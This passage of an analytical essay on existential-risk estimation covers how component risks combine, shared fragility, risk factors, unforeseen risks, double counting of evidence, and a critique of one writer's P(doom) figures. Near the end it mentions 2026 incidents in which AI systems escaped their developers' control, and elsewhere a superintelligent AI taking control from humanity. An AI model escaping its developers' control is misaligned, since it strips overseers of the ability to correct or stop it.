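Four participants in an exercise that invited criticism of Ord's book reached a similar view in *A critique of The Precipice*. They thought his mathematics for combining risks was very solid, but they doubted the numbers he put into it. They knew of no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and forecasters get almost no feedback on events that have never happened. Combining the risks carefully can't correct bad estimates, but it does show which estimates matter most to the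 total. A reader who wants a better total from this table would gain most from working on the first four rows.

### When one catastrophe forestalls another

Humanity can lose its potential only once, so if a pandemic causes extinction in 2050, AI can't do so in 2080. We can therefore define a component risk either as the chance that a danger *would* cause a catastrophe if nothing else did so first, or as the chance that it actually does. Under the second definition, only one danger can cause the catastrophe, so the total risk is exactly the sum of the component risks.

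Suppose a reader gives engineered pandemics a 20% chance of ending humanity in the first half of the century. She gives AI a 50% chance of doing so in the second half, provided that anyone is still alive. Her total is 60%, with 20 points from pandemics and 40 from AI. A new study then persuades her that the risk from pandemics is 40%. Although she has learned nothing about AI, its share falls to 30 points, because humanity now has only a 60% chance of surviving the first half of the century. Her total therefore rises by 10 points, to 70%, instead of by 20.

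This effect is smaller when the other risks are small. Write *R* for the chance that at least one of the other causes would strike. If the causes are independent, changing one component by Δ*p* changes the total by

$$\Delta T=(1-R)\,\Delta p$$

For engineered pandemics in Ord's table, *R* is about 15%, so each point added to their risk adds 0.85 points to the total. Either definition works as long as the reader doesn't mix them. In the example, someone who added the extra 20 points for pandemics without reducing AI's share would get a total of 80%.

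### When general evidence fixes the total

So far we've assumed that a finding about one cause gives no information about how dangerous the others are. But sometimes raising one estimate should lower the rest. Suppose a town's records show 100 deaths last year, and a pathologist discovers that poison caused 30 of them, rather than 10 as everyone had thought. The total is still 100, so other causes must have killed 70 people rather than the 90 previously assumed.

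Humanity's survival so far can't fix the total in this way. If two causes have probabilities *p* and *q* of striking in each century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is

$$(1-p)^n(1-q)^n$$

All the evidence about *q* is in the second factor, which doesn't contain *p*. If the reader thought beforehand that the two causes were unrelated, learning that *p* is higher gives her no reason to lower *q*. The town's records were different because they contained deaths to divide among the causes, whereas humanity's record contains no extinctions.

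The Doomsday Argument comes closer to holding the total constant. In the earlier example, a reader used her birth rank to multiply her 4% for known causes and 1% for unknown ones by 1,000 relative to survival, which gave 78% and 20%. Suppose a study convinces her to double the original 4% to 8%. The weights for known causes, unknown causes and survival become 8,000, 1,000 and 91. The probability of known causes rises to 88% and that of unknown ones falls to 11%, while the total rises only from 98% to 99%. She was already almost certain of an early end, so more evidence for one cause mostly lowers the probability of the others.

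A reader who rejects such arguments rarely has a good reason to leave her total unchanged. If she took it from a survey, the respondents probably based it on their views of specific risks, so a finding that changes those views should also change the total.

### When the causes have nothing in common

Imagine three new technologies. If one of them is dangerous, it has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and otherwise it has a 0.5% chance. The reader thinks each has a 20% chance of being dangerous, so the component risk for each is

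$$0.2\times10\%+0.8\times0.5\%=2.4\%$$

A study then produces evidence that one technology is dangerous, with a Bayes factor of 4. Her odds that it is dangerous rise from 1:4 (20%) to 4:4 (50%), and its component risk rises to 5.25%.

Suppose first that the danger of each technology depends only on its own peculiarities. One might be dangerous because it is easy to weaponise, and another because accidents with it spread. The study then has no bearing on the two unstudied technologies, which stay at 2.4% each. The total before and after the study is

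$$1-0.976^3\approx7.0\%,\qquad 1-0.9475\times0.976^2\approx9.7\%$$

This is the simplest case, and many people assume it without saying so. It suits asteroids well, since their orbits are unrelated to the risk from engineered viruses.

### When the causes share a weakness

Now suppose that either all three technologies are dangerous or none is, depending on how fragile civilisation is. Modern societies may be so fragile that any sufficiently powerful technology could bring them down, or robust enough to survive most mistakes. The reader gives fragility a 20% probability, so each component is still 2.4%.

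In a fragile civilisation, the chance that at least one of the three causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 27.1%. In a robust one it is 1 − 0.995<sup>3</sup>, or about 1.5%. Her total before the study is therefore

$$0.2\times27.1\%+0.8\times1.5\%\approx6.6\%$$

This is slightly lower than the 7.0% for separate dangers, because the catastrophes overlap more. But when the alarming study of one technology raises the probability of fragility to 50%, the total becomes

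$$0.5\times27.1\%+0.5\times1.5\%\approx14.3\%$$

More than half of this increase comes from the technologies that nobody studied. Their combined risk goes from 4.6% to 10.0%.

| | Separate dangers: total | Separate dangers: the two unstudied technologies | Shared fragility: total | Shared fragility: the two unstudied technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 7.0% | 4.7% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
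| After an alarming result (Bayes factor 4) | 9.7% | 4.7% | 14.3% | 10.0% |
| After a reassuring result (Bayes factor 1/4) | 5.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 2.1% |

A reassuring result also has a bigger effect if the danger is shared, cutting the total by more than half. This is the basis for the earlier suggestion that several safe decades should lower estimates for advanced technologies in general.

The reader may not know whether the danger is shared. If she gives each possibility a 50% chance, her total starts at 6.8% and rises to 12.0% after the alarming study. She can average the totals for the two possibilities because the alarming result was equally likely under both, so it isn't evidence for either. She mustn't apply the factor of 4 again when reports on the other two technologies cite the same evidence of fragility.

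Findings about real dangers often contain both evidence specific to one danger and evidence that bears on others. Ord notes in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) that scientists produced several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, although experts had expected it to take at least a couple of years. This is good news about pandemics but has little to do with AI or nuclear war. He also notes that countries stopped uniting against the virus after a few months and divided along familiar political lines, and that the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control did worse than he had expected. That is bad news about any danger that takes international cooperation and competent institutions to manage.

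Ord's own total depends heavily on a shared trait, people's willingness to respond to growing risks. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), he says that his 1 in 6 assumes people will respond, and that he would say about 1 in 3 if they carried on mostly ignoring the risks. Much of the response he hopes for concerns AI and engineered pandemics, his two largest named risks, and he expects near misses to make people take the risks more seriously. A reader who accepts both of his totals but expects only half of the reduction would put the total at 25%, even if she had learned nothing new about how viruses spread or AI systems work.

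### Dangers that work through other dangers

A finding can also affect the total through what Ord calls a *risk factor*, which isn't an existential risk itself. His main example is war between great powers. Countries at war, or preparing for it, build more weapons and cooperate less on everything else. He told Wiblin and colleagues that being certain of avoiding such a war this century would remove about a tenth of the existential risk. A tenth of 1 in 6 is about 1.7 percentage points, more than ten times his estimate for nuclear war and far more than all natural risks together.

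This contribution is already spread across the rows for AI, pandemics and the rest, so adding it to the table as a separate item would count the same catastrophes twice. Risk factors also overlap. If war and bad government both contribute to the same catastrophe, removing either might prevent it, so their separate contributions can add up to more than the total.

Ord's table puts the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000, but he guesses that as a risk factor it adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to the total. He is sceptical of the usual explanation, in which two disasters coincide. Two independent events with a 1 in 100 chance each have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening together. Even a 1 in 20 chance that extreme warming would multiply the risk from natural pandemics by ten would add less than 0.005 percentage points to the total, since that risk starts at 1 in 10,000.

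He finds it more plausible that ordinary warming strains governments and makes the largest risks a little worse. If it increased the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth, climate change would be responsible for about 1.2 percentage points of their combined 13.3. This is slightly more than the top of his range and about twelve times the number in its own row. So when a study changes the estimate for a small risk, the reader should also ask whether it changes any of the large ones. But she needs a reason to think it does, because almost anything that harms society could count as a risk factor. Ord worries that people will use the idea to justify working on whatever they already cared about.

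### Risks nobody has thought of

The remainder is the hardest component to estimate because there is nothing specific to study. Dickens's argument for making it large starts with a pattern in Ord's table, where natural dangers, which have always been with us, have the lowest estimates and technologies that don't fully exist yet have the highest. In general, the more recently people discovered a risk, the more dangerous it appears. If this trend continues, the worst risks may still be undiscovered.

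Dickens quotes Ord's thought experiment about scientists in 1930 listing the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed engineered pandemics, AI, and nuclear weapons, since nobody discovered fission until 1938. Most would also have missed climate change. A danger can also exist for years before anyone understands it. The United States had nuclear weapons in 1945, but scientists didn't think of nuclear winter until 1982 or 1983.

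Dickens distinguishes unknown risks that are already possible from those that need future technology. Only the first kind adds to the danger in the next few years. The second kind matters for an estimate covering a century, and would matter much more over a thousand years.

We can't take a number for unforeseen risks directly from the 1930 comparison. Ord's named causes add up to about 15.7 points, and the scientists of 1930 would have listed only about 2 of those, even if we generously credit them with natural disasters, environmental damage and all of Ord's "other" risks. If our own list were equally incomplete, unforeseen risks would need about 100 points, which is absurd. The comparison also mixes two periods, because Ord's numbers are for the century after 2020. The scientists of 1930 would have missed most of the causes of risk between 1930 and 2030, but the risk itself may have been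 fairly small for most of that time. A discovery takes decades to become a technology that can threaten everyone, so a list can omit most of the important causes without omitting a large probability.

A better method would be to check whether discoveries are slowing down. Astronomers estimate how many large asteroids they have missed partly from how rarely they now find new ones. Ord suggested to Wiblin and colleagues that somebody plot the dates when people discovered each existential risk, and said he saw no particular sign that we are running out of risks to discover. The plot would be weak evidence because it would contain perhaps a dozen discoveries. It would also concern the number of undiscovered risks, but we need their combined probability.

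#### The published estimates

Hardly anyone has put a number on the remainder. Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks is about a sixth of the sum of his estimates. He said he didn't go lower because people 50 or 100 years ago would have struggled to predict today's greatest risks, and the few who tried didn't do very well. He admitted having less to say about why he didn't go higher, apart from his hope that humanity will protect itself better in future.

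Pamlin and Armstrong's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015) includes "Unknown Consequences" in its list. Dickens gives their estimate as 0.1% over a century, while Aird's database has 0.5%. Ord's estimate is about 33 times the first figure and 7 times the second. Vice reported that their examples include a video game so addictive that people die rather than pause it, animals that become more intelligent than humans through experiments, and deadly aliens. Pamlin and Armstrong argue that risks that seem extremely unlikely individually can still add up. A hundred risks of 1 in 100,000 each would total 0.1%.

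The two estimates don't cover quite the same risks. According to Aird's essay about the table, Ord's "other anthropogenic risks" include aliens and radical scientific experiments, along with nanotechnology, permanent dystopias and microbes brought back from other planets. Pamlin and Armstrong count aliens and physics experiments as unknown consequences, so their estimate for that category includes some causes that Ord lists elsewhere. The disagreement about risks that nobody has imagined is therefore even larger than the difference between the two estimates.

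#### Objections

Broad categories of risk make a separate remainder for unknown risks less important, but only by moving the unknown into the components. Perhaps few risks are truly unknown, since Wiblin pointed out in the interview that AI covers computing, pandemics cover the life sciences and nuclear weapons cover physics, and asked what was left. But Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change comes mainly from the possibility of some mechanism that current models miss, since he knows of no plausible way for warming to cause extinction or permanent collapse. Dickens tried to write a complete list of categories and gave up after about a dozen. They were as specific as molecules that disable the machinery of our cells, yet still too vague for him to estimate their probabilities.

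Another comment on Dickens's essay notes that people once feared nuclear war would end humanity through mechanisms we no longer worry about. If many newly discovered risks turn out to be minor, the next ones may too. The commenter considers this weak evidence, and says the same of the late discovery of nuclear winter, which points the other way.

Dickens thinks the best objection is that AI matters more than any unknown risk could. A superintelligent AI could take control of the future away from humanity, which few other inventions could do. A friendly and powerful enough AI might protect us from nearly everything else. He isn't confident about this argument, but it shows that the remainder depends on AI. A reader who comes to expect safe superintelligence by 2050 should lower her estimate for unforeseen risks in the second half of the century, as well as her estimate for AI.

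The objections justify a smaller remainder than the trend alone would suggest, but they don't justify leaving it out. Ord's 3% seems more reasonable than 0.1%, although the evidence isn't good enough to rule out either.

#### When somebody finds a new risk

A newly discovered danger should usually add less to the total than its own probability, because the remainder already covered some of it. Suppose a reader thinks there are ten possible hidden dangers, each with a 1 in 3 chance of being real and, if real, a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Her remainder is about 3.3%. If researchers confirm that one of them is real, she lists it at 1% and keeps 3.0% for the other nine, so the sum rises by about 0.7 points. If they rule one out instead, the sum falls by about 0.3 points. If she adds 1% for every confirmed danger and never reduces the remainder, her total will rise steadily even when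 the discoveries match what she expected.

In this example the ten dangers are unrelated. If the reader found that several supposedly unlikely dangers were real, she would have reason to think she had underestimated the others too, and her remainder might go up despite the transfers to the list.

### Ord's later review

In February 2024 Ord reviewed how four of the largest risks had changed since he wrote his book. He concluded that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI he saw many changes but no clear overall direction. He gave no new probabilities, explaining that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had changed very much.

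Much of the risk from climate change came from the worst scenarios, and two of his updates lowered the estimated chance of those. Emissions are now heading for somewhere between the lower two of the four standard pathways, far below the one behind many of the direst predictions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has also narrowed its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. But the IPCC now expects serious harm at lower temperatures than it used to.

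For nuclear war, Ord pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. Funding for work to reduce the danger had also collapsed after the foundation that provided about 45% of it withdrew.

Simply putting these changes into Ord's table hardly affects the total. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war combined a 5% chance of a full-scale war in the next century with a 2% chance that such a war would destroy humanity's potential. Suppose the chance of war tripled to 15% and the risk from climate change fell to zero. If the risks are independent, the total would rise only from 17.8% to 17.9%. Even if the risk from nuclear war rose tenfold, the total would reach only 18.6%.

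But the war in Ukraine also affects how well the great powers cooperate, and Ord attributes about a tenth of all existential risk to the possibility of war between them. If such a war became 50% more likely, and its contribution grew in proportion, the total would rise by about 0.8 percentage points. This is more than ten times the effect of tripling the nuclear estimate and removing climate change. By the same reasoning, the failures of cooperation and of institutions during COVID-19 should make a reader less confident that humanity will respond to existential risk as well as Ord assumes when he estimates 1 in 6 rather than 1 in 3.

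There was encouraging evidence about that response as well. Ord distinguishes changes that people brought about from changes in what we know. The new estimate of how strongly the climate reacts to carbon dioxide is a change in what we know, because the climate itself didn't become safer. But emissions are lower than they would have been if nobody had acted. Governments also began to take AI seriously, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on its risks in 2023. These are signs that people can respond to a global threat, but Ord's total already assumed a substantial response, so they are a reason to lower it only if the response went better than he had expected.

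Ord's review therefore gives no strong reason to replace 1 in 6, but it doesn't show that the total has stayed the same. The total depends mostly on AI and pandemics, where he found changes in both directions but didn't say how large they were. If the risk from AI went from 10% to 12%, Ord would presumably still round it to 1 in 10, but the total would rise by 1.8 percentage points.

His assessment of AI is also nearly three years old. One reassuring change he mentioned was that language models were not inherently agents, and he thought their abilities might level off near the human range because they learned from human writing. Companies now use them as agents on a large scale, and in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed 80 years earlier.

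## Counting the same evidence twice

A reader who updates Ord's estimates has to leave out any evidence he already had when he made them. Otherwise she is *double counting*, or letting the same evidence change an estimate more than once. This is an easy mistake because evidence about existential risk tends to reach people several times. The same argument may appear in a book, then in a report that cites the book, and then in a survey of experts who have read both.

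The chain rule of probability gives the correct way to combine two pieces of evidence, *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>:

$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid H)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid \text{not }H)}=\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid H,E_1)}{P(E_2\mid \text{not }H,E_1)}$$

The last fraction is the Bayes factor of *E*<sub>2</sub> for someone who already knows *E*<sub>1</sub>. People double count when they use the factor *E*<sub>2</sub> would have had on its own. If *E*<sub>2</sub> only repeats *E*<sub>1</sub>, the correct factor is 1. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013) describes the extreme case, in which someone treats one piece of evidence as two and so squares its Bayes factor.

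Partial overlap is more common. In an earlier example, an alarming study had a 60% chance of appearing if a catastrophe was coming and a 20% chance if not. It raised a reader's estimate from 5% to 13.6%. Suppose there is a second alarming study, and she thinks there is a 75% chance that it reused the first study's data and was bound to get the same result. The chance of a second alarming result is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 90%, if the catastrophe is coming, and 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 80%, if it isn't. The Bayes factor is only 1.125, so her estimate rises to 15.1%. If she treated the studies as independent, her estimate would rise to 32%.

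The mistake can be just as costly when it affects the total. In the example of three technologies that are dangerous only if civilisation is fragile, evidence with a Bayes factor of 4 raised the probability of fragility from 20% to 50% and the total risk from 6.6% to 14.3%. Suppose a reader already had this evidence in mind when she set her prior, so that she started at 50%. If she then meets it again in a new report and applies the factor of 4, fragility goes to 80% and her total becomes

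$$0.8\times27.1\%+0.2\times1.5\%\approx22.0\%$$

The correct total is still 14.3%. Her mistake adds 7.7 percentage points, as much as the evidence itself did.

### When a finding should move the estimate

Before applying a finding's Bayes factor, a reader should check five things.

A reader's prior must leave the evidence out, or she must be able to remove it. If she remembers that a report raised her odds on fragility by a factor of 4, to 1:1, she can divide by 4 to get back to 1:4, or 20%. This works for a report she read last month, but not for facts she has known for years. Pregel (2023) explains in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"* that people draw conclusions from a known fact and run further experiments because of it. To remove the fact completely, they would have to imagine a history of science without it. Hardly anyone can say what they would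 think about nuclear war if they had never heard of Hiroshima. When a reader can't remove the evidence, she should treat it as already counted.

Each Bayes factor must also account for the evidence she has already used and what she already expected to happen. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes people who became much more worried about AI after trying a new model such as GPT-4. This makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon. But someone who was already 95% sure that such a model would arrive, whether or not AI is dangerous, learns almost nothing about the danger from its arrival.

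A study's finding has to concern the same event and period as the estimate, because mismatched events can lead to double counting. If someone adds a 1% risk of extinction from pandemics to a 5% risk of a pandemic that kills at least a tenth of humanity, they count the extinction risk twice, because the 5% already includes it.

An assumption that several arguments share should count only once. Suppose two arguments conclude that a technology is safe, and each has a 1% chance of being unsound. If their possible flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If the only doubt about either argument is whether a shared assumption is true, they fail together, and the chance is 1 in 100. With a fallback probability of 1 in 1,000, the risk from unsound arguments is then 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10 million. This is why Kent warned against treating the theoretical and astronomical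 arguments for collider safety as independent.

Finally, she has to account for how she learned of the finding. Suppose a group runs five independent studies of the kind described above and tells her only that at least one was alarming. The chance of this is 1 − 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or 99%, if the catastrophe is coming and 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%, if it isn't. The Bayes factor is about 1.5 instead of 3, so she should raise her estimate from 5% to about 7%, not 13.6%. She can cause the same problem herself by looking for reasons to lower an estimate that feels too high, because she'll usually find some.

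### A written record

Few people can remember what went into an estimate they made a year ago, so it helps to keep a record. The record should start with the prior, its date, the event and period it covers, and the main evidence behind it. Each later entry should state what is new in the finding, which assumptions it shares with earlier entries, and how the reader came across it. The table shows an invented record for the three technologies, in which every entry concerns existential catastrophe this century.

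| Entry | Overlap with earlier entries | How she found it | Bayes factor | Fragility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, based on general history | None | – | – | 20% | 6.6% |
| Report on technology A: a power failure spread much further than engineers expected | None | Next on her reading list | 4 | 50% | 14.3% |
| Report on technology B: the same power failure | Complete | Cited in the report on A | 1 | 50% | 14.3% |
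| Report on technology C: hospitals ran out of fuel after a flood | None | From a campaign that forwards only alarming reports | 1.5, reduced from 3 | 60% | 16.9% |

If she had taken the three reports at face value, with factors of 4, 4 and 3, her total would have reached 25.1%.

Someone who kept no record of the evidence behind her prior can list what she had probably read when she set it. If she still can't tell whether her prior included the power failure, she can use the average of the two possibilities as a rough compromise. If there is a 50% chance that her 20% for fragility already included it, she would move to 35%, halfway between 20% and 50%, for a total of about 10.5%.

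### Surveys and experts who share an argument

People often double count when they take a total from a survey and then update it on the arguments behind the answers. Suppose a reader adopts the 6% chance of extinction that the median expert gave in the 2022 tournament. She then reads a well-known argument that AI could cause extinction and gives it a Bayes factor of 3, which raises her estimate to 16%. But the experts had very probably met this argument before they answered, so the correct factor is close to 1. If she thinks they underestimated it, she should revise the part of the 6% that concerns AI instead of multiplying the whole figure as if the argument were new.

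Counting experts can lead to the same problem. Suppose five experts are alarmed by one argument, which justifies multiplying the odds by 3. Someone who multiplies by 3 for each expert multiplies the odds by 243, which raises a 5% estimate to 93%. The argument itself supports raising it only to 13.6%. The experts' agreement provides some further evidence, because it makes an obvious mistake in the argument less likely, but the fifth endorsement adds much less than the first.

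Aird warns users of his database that its estimates are unlikely to be very independent, since many of the estimators had talked to each other or seen each other's numbers. For example, David Denkenberger built a model in which the risk of nuclear war reduces humanity's future potential by about 0.29% a year. Anders Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.051%. The database lists these separately, but any mistake in the parts Sandberg kept would affect both. The database also includes Rohin Shah's estimate of about 5% for a catastrophe from AI, which he described as his opinion before updating on other people's views. Such a figure is especially useful for combining experts' estimates, because it is less influenced by what the others think.

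For simple averages, statisticians have a formula for how much this overlap matters. If *n* estimates are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of experts is ever worth more than 2. Nobody has measured the correlation for existential risk, but a reader who finds fifty similar estimates shouldn't assume that she has fifty times as much evidence.

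### Discounting twice

Doubts can also count twice. In an earlier example, a reader who thought an argument was 50% likely to be sound, and would otherwise have said 1%, lowered its estimate from 40% to 20.5%. Now suppose the author did this himself and published 20.5%. If the reader doesn't notice and applies the same discount again, she gets

$$0.5\times20.5\%+0.5\times1\%=10.75\%$$

She has nearly halved the estimate without any new reason for doubt. A third person who did the same to her figure would get about 5.9%. To avoid this, a reader has to find out whether a published number is what the argument implies or what the author believes after allowing for mistakes. Authors sometimes call the second kind "all things considered".

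A reader can still discount an author's final figure for a problem he overlooked. Suppose she finds a possible error in his data that has a 10% chance of invalidating the argument, independently of the doubts he considered. The chance that the argument is sound then falls from 50% to 45%. She should recalculate from his original 40%, which gives 0.45 × 40% + 0.55 × 1%, or about 18.6%.

### Old evidence and new arguments

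If evidence that a person already knows has a Bayes factor of 1, it may seem that an argument from familiar facts should never change her mind. The philosopher Clark Glymour used this problem to criticise Bayesian theories of science. In 1915 Einstein showed that his theory of gravity explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for half a century. Since the peculiarity was already certain, its probability was 1 with or without the theory, and the mathematics gives

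$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}=\frac{1\times P(H)}{1}=P(H)$$

Yet Einstein became more confident in his theory, and it would be strange to call that a mistake.

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, replies that Einstein did learn something in 1915. He already knew Mercury's orbit, but not that his theory implied it. The usual Bayesian framework can't represent this discovery because it assumes that a rational person knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. Garber finds that unreasonable because he thinks not knowing the smallest prime number above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many books are in the Library of Congress. He therefore lets a person be unsure whether a theory implies a fact, and update when she finds out.

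Philosophers still disagree about the details. Pregel notes that Garber proved only that a person *could* have beliefs for which the discovery raises her confidence, not that scientists actually have such beliefs. Jan Sprenger tried to fill this gap by asking how the discovery would affect someone who didn't yet know the evidence. Pregel objects that Einstein did know it, so Sprenger is answering a different question. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that newer versions of Garber's approach are either unsound or poorly motivated, and Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects the approach entirely in favour of a standard Bayesian solution.

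Garber's distinction is useful for estimating existential risk even if his mathematics needs repair. Suppose a reader has long known that countries keep nuclear missiles ready to launch and that their warning systems sometimes raise false alarms. An analyst then shows her that these facts make an accidental war much more likely than she had realised, because leaders have so little time to decide. Only the argument is new to her. She might think there was a 50% chance that somebody would find an argument this good if the danger was real and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The argument then has a Bayes factor of 5, which would raise an estimate of 5% to about 21%. If she had worked out the argument before she set her prior, its Bayes factor would be 1.

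Garber agrees with Glymour about one kind of case, in which someone constructs a theory specifically to explain a known fact. That fact shouldn't make her more confident in the theory, because she took it into account from the start. So a writer who invents a disaster scenario based on what went wrong during COVID-19 can't cite those failures as evidence that the scenario is likely.

### When one set of data can serve two purposes

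A rule against ever using data twice would be too strict. Steele and Werndl argue, contrary to many climate scientists, that data used to adjust a model can also support it, at least on a Bayesian view, because one update can do both.

Suppose two theories concern the chance of a near miss with nuclear weapons in each decade. Under theory A the chance is 10% or 30%, and under theory B it is 50% or 70%. All four possibilities start out equally likely. After a decade with a near miss, their probabilities are proportional to 10, 30, 50 and 70, which makes them about 6%, 19%, 31% and 44%. The near miss has both made the higher figure within each theory more likely than the lower one and raised theory B from 50% to 75%. This isn't double counting, because we multiplied each possibility's starting probability by its chance of a near miss only once.

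Adjusting each theory to the near miss and then testing the adjusted theories against that same near miss counts the evidence twice. This weights each possibility by its likelihood twice, which gives weights proportional to 100, 900, 2,500 and 4,900 and raises the probability of theory B to 88%.

Steele and Werndl find legitimate examples of double counting in climate research. Harvey and Kaufmann used the same past temperatures to estimate how strongly particles from pollution cool the planet and to show that models with both natural and human influences on the climate fit better than models with human influences alone. Steele and Werndl recommend starting from probabilities that don't yet include the data, so that no data has to be set aside for testing. In a later paper, *Model-Selection Theory*, they call the usual rule against double counting too crude.

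### An update from 3.38% to 17.42%

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) revises Liam Robins's estimate from a year earlier of the chance that AI would doom humanity. It explains almost every step, so we can check his work. He published the original estimate in June 2025, in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, and soon raised it to 3.38% after a paper by Anthropic convinced him that AI was less likely to share human interests by default.

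Both versions use a list of 11 claims by the podcast host Liron Shapira, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", where AGI means AI that outperforms people at all significant cognitive tasks. Anyone who doesn't expect doom should accept at least one. Robins gave a probability to each claim except the last, which is about whether such predictions make sense at all. In 2025, combining these probabilities gave him an "inside view" of 37.5%.

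He then multiplied this 37.5% by three discounts, which he called Bayes factors: 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters expected humanity to be fine, and 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried. The discounts multiply to 0.09, which gave him 3.38%. But Bayes factors multiply odds, not probabilities. Multiplying odds of 37.5 to 62.5 by 0.09 gives a probability of about 5.1%, so his headline figure was too low even if the discounts were right.

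The discounts also overlapped. In the 2025 debate *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira pointed out that multiplying the discounts assumes they are independent. Superforecasters and AI developers read many of the same arguments, so once Robins had counted the superforecasters' lack of concern, he should have expected some of the same from the developers.

The selection of factors was also a problem. Shapira said that the two of them could probably think of others that would push the estimate back up. Robins denied choosing his three discounts to reach a low number. But before writing, he had believed that the risk was between 1% and 5%, and in 2026 he wrote that he applied the discounts because his inside view had "seemed far too high". If an estimate seems too high, that is a good reason to look for mistakes in it, but someone who looks only for downward corrections will tend to return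 to what they believed before.

The superforecasters' figure had its own selection problem. Robins took it from a 2023 study in which sceptics of AI risk gave an average of 0.12%. Jeroen Willems, commenting on the 2025 post, pointed out that the researchers had looked for sceptical forecasters, so the result is weak evidence of what superforecasters in general believe. In the study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, noted that this excludes a future in which AI takes permanent control but keeps more than a million people alive.

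#### The 2026 revision

In 2026 Robins raised his inside view to 42.22%. He dropped the discounts for failed predictions and unworried insiders, and replaced the one for superforecasters with a weighted average. He gave 60% of the weight to their median of 0.88% for a catastrophe from AI by 2050:

$$0.6\times0.88\%+0.4\times42.22\%\approx17.42\%$$

With the 2025 discounts, the new inside view would have given only 3.8%. Robins acknowledges that most of the increase came from changing his method, not from new evidence.

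Robins had two reasons for dropping the discount for failed predictions. He no longer thinks warnings by leading AI researchers belong in the same reference class as warnings by cranks and religious prophets, which is reasonable. He also says that we could never have observed our own extinction, so we can learn nothing from our survival. Thomas's argument about survivorship counts against this, and Robins's point wouldn't apply to most failed predictions anyway. The 2025 post mentions predictions of overpopulation and global totalitarianism, which many people would have survived to see come true. The failures are still some evidence that convincing arguments for doom can be wrong. Robins hadn't counted them anywhere else, so he could have kept a small discount.

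Dropping the insiders' discount was a better decision. By August 2026 many insiders were openly worried, which should count as evidence of danger if their earlier silence had counted as evidence of safety. That would justify a factor above 1, but much of their alarm came from incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control. Robins had already used those incidents to revise two of the claims. He lowered his probability that intelligence makes AI moral from 30% to 15%, and raised his probability that people would stop a rogue AI from 20% to 30%, because the incidents had served as warnings. A separate factor for the insiders' alarm would count many of the same events again.

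Averaging also suits the superforecasters better than multiplying does. They know most of the public evidence that Robins knows, so their estimate is mainly a second opinion on it. Robins cut their weight from 80% to 60%, partly because they had given only a 2.3% chance to AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But the survey he uses took place almost a year after that result, and their estimates of the risk had risen since earlier surveys. They may therefore have already corrected for part of the mistake, in which case his lower weight partly counts it twice. They may still be too slow to update, though.

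#### What counts as doom

The two numbers in the average also describe different events. The superforecasters estimated the chance that AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Robins advises people to specify what they mean by "doom", but his own figure seems to combine several outcomes.

We can see this by reconstructing his calculation. He reports a 42.22% chance of doom, a 14.58% chance of a narrow escape and a 43.20% chance of a safe outcome. We get exactly these numbers if we assume that superhuman AI has a 20% chance of leading to doom even when it never becomes a hostile threat. The 20% is what remains after he gives an 80% chance to the claim that "we'll enjoy peace" once people know how to align superintelligent AI. Doom without a hostile threat contributes 9.3 of the 42.2 percentage points. But in 2025 he had explained the 80% as the chance of a utopian future, so the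 other 20% could include futures that fall well short of utopia without killing a tenth of humanity.

The table shows how much each of these choices matters.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| 2025, as published | 3.4% |
| 2025, with the discounts applied to the odds | 5.1% |
| 2026 inside view with the 2025 discounts, as Robins applied them | 3.8% |
| 2026, as published | 17.4% |
| 2026, without doom from AI that never becomes a hostile threat | 13.7% |
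| 2026, with the superforecasters' estimate for 2100 (2.4%) | 18.3% |
| 2026, averaging the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities | 4.9% |

The different dates hardly matter, and removing the doubtful futures lowers the result by less than 4 points. The method of averaging matters far more. Robins says he could just as well have adjusted his estimate logarithmically, which would have given him 4.9% with the same 60% weight. All the changes to his inside view over the year add only about 2 points to the 2026 average.

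## When the direct estimate and the sum of the parts disagree

Suppose a reader directly estimates total risk at 3%, based on humanity's record and her general sense of how dangerous the century is. She then goes through the causes individually and gives AI 10%, engineered pandemics 3%, and everything else, including unforeseen risks, 2%. Each figure is the chance that this cause is the one that brings about the catastrophe, so her total should be their sum, 15%. She can't consistently keep both totals, and the laws of probability don't determine which one she should change.

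### Two estimates of one quantity

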